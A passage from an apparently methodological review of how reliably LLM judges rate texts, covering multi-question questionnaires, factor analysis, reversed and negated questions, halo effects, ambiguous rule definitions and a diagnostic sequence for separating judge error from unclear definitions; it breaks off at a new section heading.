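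Hua and colleagues' criticism applies to the other experiments to different degrees. It clearly applies to the survey answers in Barrie and colleagues' study, where the instability largely disappeared when the malformed answers did. Purushothama and colleagues took each verdict from the probabilities of the model's first word, one of the criticized methods, but they also checked the written answers. Yagubyan's majority verdicts are harder to attribute to unreadable answers, because a judge that picks A most of the time under one prompt and B most of the time under another has given readable answers to both. Researchers can check for the problem by counting unreadable answers and refusals separately for each wording before calculating agreement.

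## Studies that use several different questions for one property

The questions "Does the reply flatter the user?" and "Does the reply avoid giving the user bad news?" differ much more than two versions of a question where "evaluate" replaces "assess". Questionnaires for people contain questions that differ this much, and some researchers have built similar sets for language models.

### A questionnaire about the authors of tweets

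Simons and colleagues wanted to measure three properties of the attitude expressed in a tweet: how certain the author is, how important the issue is to the author, and whether the author sees it as a moral matter. Psychologists already had questionnaires for all three. The workflow of Simons and colleagues has six steps:

1. Define the property and look for an existing questionnaire that measures it.
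2. Turn its questions into prompts with a common answer scale.
3. Have the model answer every prompt for a sample of texts.
4. In one part of the sample, use factor analysis to see which questions belong together, and drop those that do not fit.
5. In a second part, calculate Cronbach's alpha and McDonald's omega for the remaining questions.
6. In a third part, compare the scores with an outside criterion.

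The researchers took seven questions about certainty, eight about importance and four about moral conviction, and rewrote each as a statement about the tweet's author. Each prompt showed the tweet, one statement and five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researchers converted the answers to numbers from −2 to 2. The tweets were about atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and abortion, and each part of the sample contained about 1,354 of them. GPT-3.5 Instruct gave an answer other than the five permitted ones only five times in 77,197 prompts, so formatting errors cannot explain the results.

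### How factor analysis works

The formula for omega assumes that one hidden quantity underlies all the ratings. Factor analysis allows for several, called factors. It uses the correlations between questions to estimate how many factors there are and how strongly each question reflects each one.

Suppose a judge answers two questions about flattery and two about factual accuracy. The questions within each pair correlate at 0.64, but questions from different pairs correlate at only 0.20. In a model with one factor, the correlation between two questions is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 would explain the 0.64 within each pair, but they would also predict 0.64 between pairs. A model with two factors fits better if each question has a loading of 0.8 on its own factor and the factors correlate at 0.31. The predicted correlation between questions from different pairs is then 0.8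 × 0.31 × 0.8 = 0.20.

Researchers decide how many factors to keep by looking at the eigenvalues of the correlation table. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variance that one successive dimension accounts for, measured in units of one question's variance. In the example, the eigenvalues are 2.04, 1.24, 0.36 and 0.36, which add up to four because there are four questions. Parallel analysis compares them with the eigenvalues of random data of the same size. With more than a thousand texts, the random eigenvalues would all be close to 1, so only the first two dimensions have clearly larger eigenvalues than random data would produce.

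Many sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well. Researchers therefore "rotate" the solution, choosing the set in which each question loads strongly on as few factors as possible. Simons and colleagues chose a rotation that lets the factors correlate, because they expected the three properties to be related.

### Which statements survived

Parallel analysis suggested five factors for the three properties. One factor mainly reflected certainty and another moral conviction. Importance was spread over two factors, and the fifth had no clear meaning.

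The researchers dropped seven of the 19 statements. Three statements about certainty loaded most strongly on the factor for moral conviction. One of these said that the author considers their attitude "the correct attitude to have", which a careful reader might also take as a moral claim. One statement about moral conviction loaded mainly on the unexplained fifth factor. The other three made up the smaller of the two importance factors. (The paper's text and its table of loadings disagree about which certainty statements remained, but only the table fits the rule that the researchers describe.)

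In the second part of the sample, alpha and omega for the remaining statements ranged from 0.82 to 0.97, which is good by the usual standards. The last two columns below are derived from the published loadings.

| Property | Statements at the start | Statements kept | Omega | Average correlation between statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 7 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Importance | 8 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
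| Moral conviction | 4 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

These figures are probably a little too high for the scores themselves, because the researchers used polychoric correlations. These estimate how closely two answers would be related if the model could answer on a continuous scale instead of in five steps.

The average correlations are well above the range of 0.15 to 0.50 that Clark and Watson recommend. Similar wording probably explains part of this. The statements kept for importance include "This issue is important to the author personally", "The author personally cares about this issue" and "This issue means a lot to the author". All three statements kept for moral conviction contain the word "moral", while the one the researchers dropped refers to "fundamental right and wrong" instead. Selecting questions by their loadings can therefore reduce a varied questionnaire to near-paraphrases.

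### Results from newer questionnaires

GPT-3.5 is an old model, but answers to questions about one property are not always consistent in newer studies either. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) describes an instrument with six questions for each of nine dimensions. With 594 cases, alpha was 0.54 for handling complexity and 0.53 for controlling hallucinations. All six questions about handling complexity were related, but only weakly. Four of the questions about controlling hallucinations formed a usable core, and the other two diverged from it.

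Two other results from the instrument show that alpha can be low for reasons unrelated to the questions. In an earlier batch of 300 cases, alpha for the same two dimensions was 0.01 and 0.03 because the stored answers were corrupted. For a third dimension, tool use, alpha fell from 0.76 to 0.11 after a revision because the scores had bunched at the top of the scale. A researcher who finds an alpha near zero should check the raw answers before rewriting the questionnaire.

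A set of questions can also be very consistent and still disagree with other questions about the same property. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models to describe their own behaviour rather than judge texts. The questionnaire had 240 statements to agree or disagree with and 60 scenarios with four options each. Every model answered every question 30 times, each in a new conversation. The 100 statements that Contreras kept formed five factors with alphas of 0.93 to 0.97.

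But the scenarios and the statements ranked the models quite differently. For the same intended dimension, the two rankings had an average correlation of −0.07. With only five scenarios per dimension, the scenario scores may be noisy, but noise alone would not usually remove the correlation. Simons and colleagues used the agree-or-disagree format for all 19 statements, so their alphas cannot show whether another format would have given similar results.

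### Reversed questions

Suppose a judge tends to agree with any statement it receives. If a text deserves a rating of t on a five-point scale, the judge gives it t + b, where b is the size of this bias. When the statement is reversed, the text deserves 6 − t, and the judge gives it 6 − t + b. Subtracting this rating from 6 gives t − b. The two ratings now differ by 2b, which reveals the bias, and their average is t, which removes it.

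Simons and colleagues used two reversed statements, both about importance: "The author does not care personally about this issue" and "The author does not have very intense feelings about this issue". After conversion, these had loadings of 0.90 and 0.77 on the smaller importance factor. One positively worded statement also loaded on that factor, at 0.56, and the other five formed the larger factor.

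Both reversed statements were dropped before alpha and omega were calculated, so the values of 0.82 to 0.97 apply only to statements that point in the same direction. A tendency to agree with any statement could have raised these values. Both reversed statements also contain "does not", so the split may come from the negation rather than the reversal. A reversed statement without "not", such as "The author is indifferent to this issue", would have helped to separate the two.

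Ahn and Yin tested negation more directly by comparing the options a model chose when asked for the correct ones with those it left out when asked for the incorrect ones. The average mismatch was 40% for GPT-4, 60% for Qwen 2.5 and 80% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

The scoring is strict. If a model picks the right option and later overlooks just one of the wrong ones, the mismatch for that problem is 33%. GPT-4's 40% therefore does not mean that it reversed its verdict on 40% of the problems.

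Paraphrasing would not have revealed the contradictions. On one set of problems, GPT-4's mismatch was 38.7%, 38.8% and 37.2% under three wordings of the two prompts. Repeating the prompts five times changed the mismatch by less than one percentage point. Llama 3 and Falcon often contradicted themselves when Ahn and Yin reversed a prompt, even though their answers varied little across repetitions and paraphrases.

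Difficulty with negation probably explains part of the problem. Models that made more errors on a separate test of negation also had larger mismatches, but the correlation of 0.67 is based on only six models. GPT-4's mismatch fell when the prompt explained that the incorrect options are those that differ from the correct ones, and also when the prompt included the reasoning that led to each option.

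A preference for certain words or positions can produce the same kind of contradiction. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports that models answered "before" more often than "after" when asked about the order of events. A judge that picks the first of two replies whenever it is unsure will name the same reply as both more and less sycophantic. A commenter on Oesterheld's article reported poor agreement between "which is more Y" and "which is less Y", and this preference for the first reply could explain some of it. The commenter also said that consistency between rephrased questions rises clearly with a model's capability.

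Evidence from 2026 fits that remark. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in a workplace survey as simulated employees and compared their answers with those of 263 real employees. In all 31 models that they checked for this, answers to reversed statements moved in the opposite direction to answers to the other statements, as they should. The models' tendency to agree was only slightly stronger than people's. Contreras found that the gap between ordinary and reversed statements in the final questionnaire was at most 0.22 points on a five-point scale, although two of the five factors had few reversed statements left. Neither result comes from models judging texts, so researchers still need to test reversed questions on their own judge.

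### Whether a judge's criteria are distinct

A set of questions can also fail because answers about different properties agree too closely. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined this in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares chatbots' answers to 500 user requests with a baseline model's answers. Four judges rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict.

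Alpha was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style, but Feuer and colleagues calculated it across the user requests, not across differently worded questions to the judge. A high value therefore means that a chatbot's results on some requests predict its results on others. It does not show whether rewording the judge's question would change the ratings. A high alpha is also easy to reach with so many requests. If the calculation included all 500, an alpha of 0.90 would require an average correlation of only 0.02 between pairs of requests.

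Ratings on most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, which made the criteria hard to tell apart. Feuer and colleagues test for this with the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, the average correlation between ratings on two different criteria divided by the typical correlation between ratings on the same criterion. If ratings correlate at 0.60 within each criterion and at 0.54 between the two, the ratio is 0.90. Researchers usually want it below 0.85.

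Some of this overlap may be real, since a chatbot that answers more correctly probably also answers more completely. Simons and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when their scores for certainty, importance and moral conviction correlated with one another at more than 0.62, because people are often more certain about issues that matter to them.

The overlap could also come from a general impression that spreads to every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. In that case, the ratings on the five criteria should predict the overall verdict well. For GPT-4o-mini, they explained 74% of the variance in the overall verdict, which fits. For DeepSeek-R1 without step-by-step reasoning, they explained only 10% to 13%, so a general impression cannot fully explain the overlap for that judge.

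### How agreement can be manufactured

The judges in the study by Feuer and colleagues gave all six ratings in a single response, so each rating could influence the next. When the researchers collected the ratings one criterion at a time, the numbers changed considerably but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. They conclude that joint rating did not cause the overlap between criteria. That conclusion is reasonable for rankings of chatbots, but the result does not show that ratings of individual answers would remain as closely linked if collected separately.

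In the workplace survey, the models answered all 68 questions in one call. For 79% of the combinations of model and subscale, alpha was higher than in the human data, by a median of 0.05. The models' answers also distinguished related subscales less well than people's answers did. On average, 67% of the subscale pairs exceeded the limit of 0.85 for the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, compared with 33% in the human data.

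Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the high alphas to the narrow range of the models' answers, whose standard deviation was about half as large as in people. This cannot be the full explanation, because shrinking every answer towards the middle by the same factor leaves alpha unchanged. The answers to different questions must also have correlated more strongly with each other than people's did. The researchers offer two hypotheses for why. The model may form one overall impression from the employee's profile, such as "hardworking", and answer every question to match. Or it may choose a number early on and reuse it for later questions with similar wording.

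For five models and 30 simulated employees, the researchers also split the survey into three calls or twelve. With three calls, the scores differed from the single-call scores by an average of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, depending on the model. With twelve, the difference reached 1.26 for one model. The researchers see this as a loss of consistency and prefer the single call. But the result gives anyone testing reliability a reason to prefer separate calls, since some of the consistency in the single call may exist only because the model could see its earlier answers. It is unclear how much, because the researchers compared subscales only for the single-call answers.

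In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) wanted varied responses to 13 statements about product recommendations and shopping on Amazon, but repeated runs gave nearly the same answers. So they began each run with a random statement and a random answer to it. The model then received the remaining statements in random order and predicted the most likely answer to each, given all the answers so far.

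If the random start is a statement that recommendations do not make shopping more enjoyable, the natural continuation is to answer as a dissatisfied customer. Answers to related statements will then agree with each other within a run, but differ between runs because the start is random. Li and colleagues found that related answers agreed for every model except LLaMA-2 and took this as evidence of psychological reasoning, but it may show only that the models can continue a pattern.

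Separate calls prevent a judge from copying its earlier answers, but they do not prevent a halo effect, because each call gives the same text to the same model. Reversed questions do not reliably catch the effect. A judge with a favorable impression of a reply may rate it low for flattery and high for challenging the user, and these ratings agree perfectly once the reversed scale is converted. A better check is to add a few questions about an unrelated property, such as grammar. If the sycophancy ratings correlate as strongly with the grammar ratings as with one another, they probably reflect the judge's general impression of the reply.

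A researcher can check for the effect of a shared call by asking the same questions about a few hundred texts both together in one call and in separate calls. If the average correlation between questions is much higher when they share a call, the extra agreement comes from the format.

### What averaging can improve

Averaging over several questions reduces repeat noise and the effects of individual wordings, but not an error that all the questions share. Take the earlier example in which 36% of the variance in each rating reflects sycophancy, 30% is a shared error and 34% is specific to the wording:

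| Questions averaged | Reliability | Correlation with sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The first few questions bring most of the benefit. After that, reliability continues to rise towards 1, but the correlation with sycophancy hardly changes.

Simons and colleagues compared their averaged scores with those from a single prompt about whether a tweet's author felt strongly about the topic. When they used the scores to distinguish supportive tweets from tweets that took no position, a measure of fit was 0.04 to 0.07 for the averages and 0.01 for the single prompt. The averages had no such advantage for opposing tweets. The single prompt allowed only two answers, which may also explain some of the difference.

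Averaging over models can fail for the same reason as averaging over questions. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged the answers of all 37 models, the result resembled the human data less than any single model's answers did. The average scored 0.56 on their similarity scale from 0 to 1, while individual models scored 0.59 to 0.81. They suggest that the models made similar errors, so averaging kept those errors but removed much of the variation between respondents.

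Averaging a judge's answers to several questions does not remove the effects of an answer scale or general instructions that all the questions share. These effects can be large. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges of sentiment and toxicity, and changing only the rating scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. In a separate task, where the judges marked answers as accurate or inaccurate, more detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points.

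Averaging also cannot reveal differences that a judge misses under every question. If a judge gives every text a 3 under each of ten questions, every text's average is also 3. Chen and colleagues prove that a judge's stability under irrelevant changes puts no limit on its sensitivity to relevant ones, in either direction.

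## When disagreement between questions points to an unclear definition

In the invented sycophancy table, reply 4 has ratings of 4, 5 and 2. Their average of about 3.7 may hide the fact that the researcher never decided whether an accurate but flattering reply counts as sycophantic. Suppose a user wrote that tomatoes are botanically a fruit and asked whether that was right, and the chatbot confirmed it and praised the user's sharp eye. The reply deserves a high rating on question B because it tells the user what they want to hear, and a low one on question C because it is accurate. Question A only uses the word "sycophantic", so the judge has to decide what the word covers.

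The definition used for the table describes a tendency to flatter users and agree with them instead of informing them. It doesn't cover a reply that both agrees with the user and informs them, so even a perfect judge couldn't tell from it whether 2 or 5 is the better rating.

The same gap may affect reply 3, whose ratings of 3, 4 and 4 look close together. Question C produces lower ratings than the other two on average, which hides part of the disagreement. Subtracting each question's average from its ratings removes that difference:

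| Reply | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| 4 | +1.0 | +1.2 | −0.6 |

Reply 3 is about average on A and B but well above average on C. It could be a curt reply that endorses a user's mistake, so it puts agreement above accuracy without flattering the user. Reply 4 would then be the opposite case, a reply that flatters the user without misinforming them.

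A poor judge could produce the same numbers, for instance because it doesn't know that tomatoes are a fruit. But if the definition is unclear, the disagreements should be concentrated in texts with a common feature, such as a user who is right. Other capable judges, including people, should have trouble with the same texts, and adding a sentence to the definition that says how to rate them should make the ratings more consistent. If the judge is poor, better judges should agree on these texts without any change to the definition. In the study of reported teammate errors, using more capable models led to the same mistake, which suggested that the problem was in the question rather than the judge.

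### How content analysts revise a codebook

People who classify texts by hand address this problem by writing a codebook that defines each category and having several coders apply it to the same texts. *Codebook Development for Team-Based Qualitative Analysis* (MacQueen et al., 1998) describes this routine, drawing on work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Each entry in its codebooks has six parts: the code, a brief definition, a full definition, when to use the code, when not to use it, and examples.

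Two or more coders first code the same sample independently. If their results differ too much, they and the team leader review the differences to find the cause. Sometimes a coder has misunderstood the guidelines and needs more training. In other cases the codebook has a flaw, such as two overlapping categories. The team then rewrites the definition, reviews everything it has already coded, recodes where necessary and checks agreement again.

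For sycophancy, the guidance on when not to use the code might be "Do not count agreement with a correct statement unless the reply also praises the user." Reply 4 would still count because of its compliment, but a plain "Yes, that's right" would not.

Human coders can also agree because of decisions that aren't written in the codebook. After discussing hard cases, they remember what the group decided, but a newcomer who has only the codebook may still disagree with them. An LLM judge that receives each text in a separate call is in the newcomer's position. The researcher therefore has to put every decision into the prompt, but can be sure that the judge isn't relying on a discussion that other researchers can't see.

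### Whether two wordings ask the same question

Disagreement between a judge's answers to two questions is evidence that the judge is unreliable only if the questions ask for the same judgement. Choi and colleagues treat a full rewording as a new instrument because rewriting whole sentences, reordering a rubric or reframing the task substantially changes a model's output. In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues instead treat two fully reworded instructions as the same question and count any extra disagreement between them as sensitivity to wording.

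A paraphrase test is supposed to detect changes in a judge's output, so a large change can't by itself prove that the questions were different. If it did, no judge could fail the test. But if the questions do differ in meaning, a judge that answers both correctly will look unstable, as Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge.

Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge how little they know about their forty pairs of instructions. The reading difficulty of the two instructions in a pair can differ by up to 3.7 US school grades. The search query starts 9% of the way through one relevance instruction and 46% of the way through another. Language models checked the pairs and found them all equivalent, but the researchers give this result no weight because the models had consulted the program that generated the pairs and its equivalence tests instead of judging the pairs as shown.

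One of their open questions is whether a given judge treats "factually correct" and "accurate" as meaning the same thing. Many people would call it correct to say that light travels at 300,000 kilometres per second, but a strict reader might not call the statement accurate, because the true figure is about 299,792. A definition that specifies how to treat rounded numbers would make the two questions equivalent for this statement. Without one, a judge that answers yes to the first and no to the second has not clearly made a mistake.

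Two questions are equivalent for a text if the researcher's definition requires the same answer to both, so equivalence is easier to establish when that definition is written out in detail. The coherence instructions in JudgeSense don't define coherence, so some of the large loss of agreement on that task could come from two reasonable readings of the word.

Comparing several models can also help show whether a rewording changed a question's meaning. If it did, capable judges should change their ratings in the same direction. If it only triggered a quirk in one model, other models should react differently. In Messing's study of safety ratings, rewording had a tiny effect common to all judges and a much larger effect specific to each judge, so the wordings probably meant nearly the same thing. This evidence is weaker when the models had similar training, because they may share quirks.

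### More detailed criteria

If vague criteria cause disagreement, more precise ones should reduce it. Choi and colleagues tested this on TopicalChat, a collection of conversations with human ratings on five criteria. They measured how far small edits to the prompt disturbed the ratings, first with the original criteria, then with more detailed ones, and finally with detailed criteria and an instruction to reason step by step. In these results for GPT-4o, lower is better and their cut-off is 0.10:

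| Criterion | Original | Detailed | Detailed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Naturalness | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Coherence | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Engagingness | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Groundedness | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Detailed criteria helped on four of the five. For the six judges other than GPT-4o-mini, the figure fell in 22 of 30 combinations of judge and criterion, rose in seven and stayed the same in one. This is reasonable evidence that vague criteria were part of the problem.

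Step-by-step reasoning helped less than GPT-4o's result for naturalness suggests. Choi and colleagues write that it brought further improvement, but adding it to the detailed criteria raised the figure in 22 of 35 combinations across all seven judges. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure rose on every criterion, including from 0.21 to 0.47 on naturalness.

Detailed criteria changed the average of the second measure, marginal reliability, by less than 0.01 across all judges and criteria, although GPT-4o's marginal reliability for naturalness rose from 0.57 to 0.83. On the whole, the ratings depended less on the exact wording of the prompt but did not distinguish the texts any better.

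The improvement may instead come from the prompt being longer. The edits are the same size however long the prompt is, so they change a smaller share of a longer one. A fairer comparison would include a prompt of the same length whose extra sentences are unrelated to the criteria. If that prompt made the ratings just as consistent, clearer definitions would not be the reason for the improvement.

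### Finding and rewriting unclear rules

AI developers face a similar problem when they write rules for a chatbot and have a model judge whether its replies comply. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to find the rules that most needed rewriting. They had five open models apply 56 rules, adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its chatbot Claude, to replies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was over 85%.

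They also used a single model and told it to read each rule in 12 different ways, adapted from the principles that judges use to interpret statutes. A narrow reading keeps to the literal words, for example, and a broad one follows the rule's purpose. The researchers then measured disagreement by entropy:

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over the possible verdicts)

Here p is the share of readings that lead to a given verdict. With two possible verdicts, entropy is 0 if all 12 readings agree, 0.41 if they split 11 to 1, and 1 if they split evenly.

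None of the five rules with the most disagreement between models was among the five with the most disagreement between readings. The first five included rules about caution and about assumptions regarding the user. The second five concerned cruelty, privacy, freedom of thought, threats to humanity and long-term risks. Two random lists of five from 56 rules would have nothing in common 61% of the time, so this result is no evidence that the two methods detect the same thing. A researcher who finds disagreement between models should not assume that the text of the rule is its only cause.

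The researchers rewrote the second list in two ways. In the first, a smaller model produced ten candidate versions of a rule per round, for up to ten rounds, and the researchers kept the version with the lowest entropy on a set of difficult conversations each time. In the second, they trained the smaller model to reduce entropy, with a penalty for large edits. Seven people compared the old and new rules, and the researchers selected versions that most of the seven did not think changed the meaning substantially. The table shows shortened versions of the rules and their average entropy on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

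| Original: a reply must | Revised: a reply must | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect people's privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
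| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three rewrites turn a duty into a prohibition. A reply with a pasta recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so on a literal reading it breaks the original rule, while on a sensible one the rule doesn't apply. Under the revised rule the recipe plainly complies. The rewrite settles a real gap in the definition, but it also permits a neutral reply to a user who praises torture, which the original rule arguably forbade. (The discussion in the paper describes this change in the opposite direction from its own list of rules.)

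The last two rewrites are harder to explain, because "prioritize actions that reduce risks" hardly seems more precise than "minimize risks". Perhaps all 12 readings now lead to the same verdict on ordinary conversations that have nothing to do with the fate of humanity. Low entropy does not show that a rule still separates good replies from bad ones, since a rule that every reply satisfies also has zero entropy. Anyone who revises a definition this way should also check how many texts receive each verdict before and after the change. He et al. warn that a more consistent rule may not match what its author intended.

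They also tried leaving the rules unchanged and giving all five models the same instruction on how to interpret them. On the five rules tested, the models generally disagreed less than without an instruction. Many of the instructions helped with the rule on assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule on humanity's benefit.

### The same rule alone and among others

A judge's reading of a rule can change even when the rule's wording stays the same. In a follow-up from the same group, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 conversations and a simplified set of 57 rules from the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. Each judge assessed every rule in a separate call and all 57 together in one call.

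Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when the judge saw the rule alone than when it saw the full set. The judge almost always found fewer violations with the full set. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the full set.

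Liao and colleagues also counted how often the verdict on the whole set of rules differed from the one implied by the separate verdicts, which treat the set as broken if any rule is violated. The two differed in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some of this increase could occur even if the surrounding rules had no effect on the judge. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1% of separate calls, and the errors were independent, checking 57 rules would produce at least one false report in 44% of conversations. The rule-by-rule comparison doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the surrounding rules matter.

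A more lenient verdict is not necessarily wrong, because the rules have no official answers, and lawyers also read a provision in light of the whole statute. Two examples that Liao and colleagues published alongside the paper show different causes of disagreement. In one, a chatbot urged a user who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over the wheel from a much drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged that the reply encouraged illegal behavior when given the relevant rule alone, but that it encouraged safe behavior when given the full set. Both views are defensible, because the rule does not cover cases where every option in view is illegal. In the other, a chatbot told a user in distress that their family would be better off if they died. Olmo-3-32B found a violation of the rule against encouraging self-harm when given that rule alone, but excused the reply as cautious when given all 57 rules. The judge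 was wrong here, because no sensible reading of the rule permits that reply.

If either unclear rules or the judge were the only cause of disagreement, changing the other should not help. Liao and colleagues tried changing each. Requiring a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. Training was more effective. After Gemma-4-31B was trained to match its overall verdicts to its separate ones, its inconsistency on new conversations fell from 71% to 38%. The researchers could equally have trained it to match its separate verdicts to its overall ones, so the gain shows that the judge can apply one reading of the rules more consistently, but not that the reading is right.

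The researchers had the original Gemma-4-31B rewrite the rules and look for conversations where the new rules were still ambiguous. They ran this process ten times and kept the two sets of rules with the best training results. With the same judge, 18% and 21% of 500 new conversations went from inconsistent to consistent under these sets, while 4% went from consistent to inconsistent. Both sets include rules about which other rules take priority and when exceptions apply.

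Since both approaches helped, Liao and colleagues conclude that the judge and the rules each contribute to the inconsistency. However, the two sets of revised rules were the best of ten, so a typical revision may help less. Exceptions can also raise consistency by reducing the number of possible violations, even if the remaining rules are no clearer.

### Texts with more than one defensible rating

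Rewriting a definition until all disagreement disappears is not always desirable, because several ratings of one text can be correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe two reasons for this in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of their paper on judges without gold labels. The text may be ambiguous because context is missing. For instance, a remark that would insult a stranger may be a joke between friends. Or the property may be vague because its definition is incomplete, as with reply 4.

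Most studies make raters choose a single answer even if they consider several reasonable, which loses information. Suppose 100 people split evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic". Half may be sure that the text is toxic and half that it is not, or all 100 may find both answers reasonable and pick one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish such cases unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers fit. One solution is to add the option "maybe" and instruct raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

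Their alternative is the response set, in which a rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply. Whoever uses the ratings then decides how to treat unclear cases. A moderation team might remove every comment for which "toxic" is a reasonable answer, while a researcher who wants a conservative estimate might count only comments for which it is the only reasonable answer.

The rating format can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets.

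An earlier version of the paper analyzed existing toxicity ratings in which the lowest option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody knew what share of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several assumptions. If the share was 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of five judges at deciding which comments to filter. If it was 30% or more, Mistral Small was best. At 40%, Mistral Small's decisions matched the human ratings every time, compared with 42% of the time for Claude Sonnet. At zero, Mistral Small's matched only 6% of the time. Mistral Small probably flagged nearly every comment, which is right only if nearly every comment counts as toxic. The choice of judge depended on the unknown share, so better agreement statistics could not have settled it.

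Specifying the task fully also reduces the number of human ratings needed. In the simulations for the same version, one rating per text led to as good a choice of judge as three did when the task left unclear cases open.

A researcher can apply the idea to an LLM judge by asking it for every rating that a reasonable reader of the definition could give. If the judge gives the range 2 to 5 for reply 4 on both question A and question C, it does not contradict itself, and its single ratings of 4 and 2 were both choices from that range. A judge that always answered 5 would also be consistent, but no more correct. The researcher can still adopt a rule that such replies count as 2, but should report it as a decision about what to measure rather than a discovery about the replies.

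### A diagnostic sequence

When several questions about one property produce different ratings, the easiest check is to rerun each prompt unchanged. If the answers to one question vary as much as the answers to different questions, random variation between runs is enough to explain the disagreement, and averaging several runs will reduce it.

Next, the researcher should check whether one question gets consistently higher ratings than another by subtracting each question's average from its ratings. If most of the differences between questions disappear, the questions probably set different thresholds for the same property. Describing each point on the scale may fix this, and a study that only ranks the texts can ignore it. In the sycophancy table, subtracting the averages brings the ratings from A and B together on reply 4 but leaves C's rating far from both.

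The researcher can sort the texts by their remaining variance to see whether the disagreement is spread over many texts or concentrated in a few, then read the 20 with the most disagreement and 20 with little. If the 20 with the most disagreement have nothing in common, an unreliable judge is more likely than a gap in the definition. If they share a feature, the pattern needs testing, because a reader who looks hard enough can find a pattern in any 20 texts. Suppose the user seems to be right in all of them. Someone who hasn't seen the ratings could read another 200 replies and mark those where the user is right. If the adjusted ratings under A and C differ by an average of 1.5 points in the marked replies and 0.2 points in the others, the definition probably fails to cover that case.

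Other models and a few people should then answer the same questions about the texts that caused disagreement. The people should also say which other ratings they would accept.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Other models and people give matching answers to both questions | The original judge is poor |
| Models and people all give different answers to the two questions, in the same direction | The questions ask for different things |
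| Each model has trouble with different texts | The models are sensitive to wording in their own ways |
| People agree but the models don't | The prompt omits something people take for granted, or the models share a weakness |
| People disagree with one another about a single question, or accept several ratings | The definition is incomplete or the text lacks context |

If the results suggest that the definition is unclear, the researcher can add a rule for the unclear case, with one example that meets the definition and one that doesn't. For sycophancy, it may be better to measure flattery and misplaced agreement separately, since replies 3 and 4 differ in this way. If both readings are legitimate and the study doesn't need to choose between them, the researcher can use response sets to keep both. In each case, someone who did not write the revision should check it against the original for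 changes in meaning.

The last step is to retest the questions on new texts, because a rule written for 20 difficult replies may fit only those 20. The new set should include plenty of texts with the problematic feature. The researcher should compare the new definition with the old one and with a version of the old one padded with irrelevant text to the same length as the new one. If the new definition makes the ratings agree more, mainly on texts with that feature, and the padded one does not, the old definition was probably at fault. If the new and padded definitions help equally, the length of the prompt may be responsible. If the ratings agree more because nearly every text now gets the same one, the new definition has removed the differences that the judge was supposed to measure. If the disagreement remains even though people apply the new rule easily, the judge cannot follow the definition,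 and the researcher needs a different judge.

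## Whether consistent judges are also accurate

If two questions are equivalent and have only one correct answer, a judge that answers them differently is wrong at least once. Inconsistency therefore sets a minimum error rate. For example, a judge that changes its yes-or-no verdict on 20% of texts when a researcher rewords the question is wrong at least 10% of the time, averaged over the two wordings. But a judge that never changes its verdict could still be wrong about every text, so researchers have to compare verdicts with an outside standard to find out whether consistent judges tend to be accurate.

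### Consistency and error across judges

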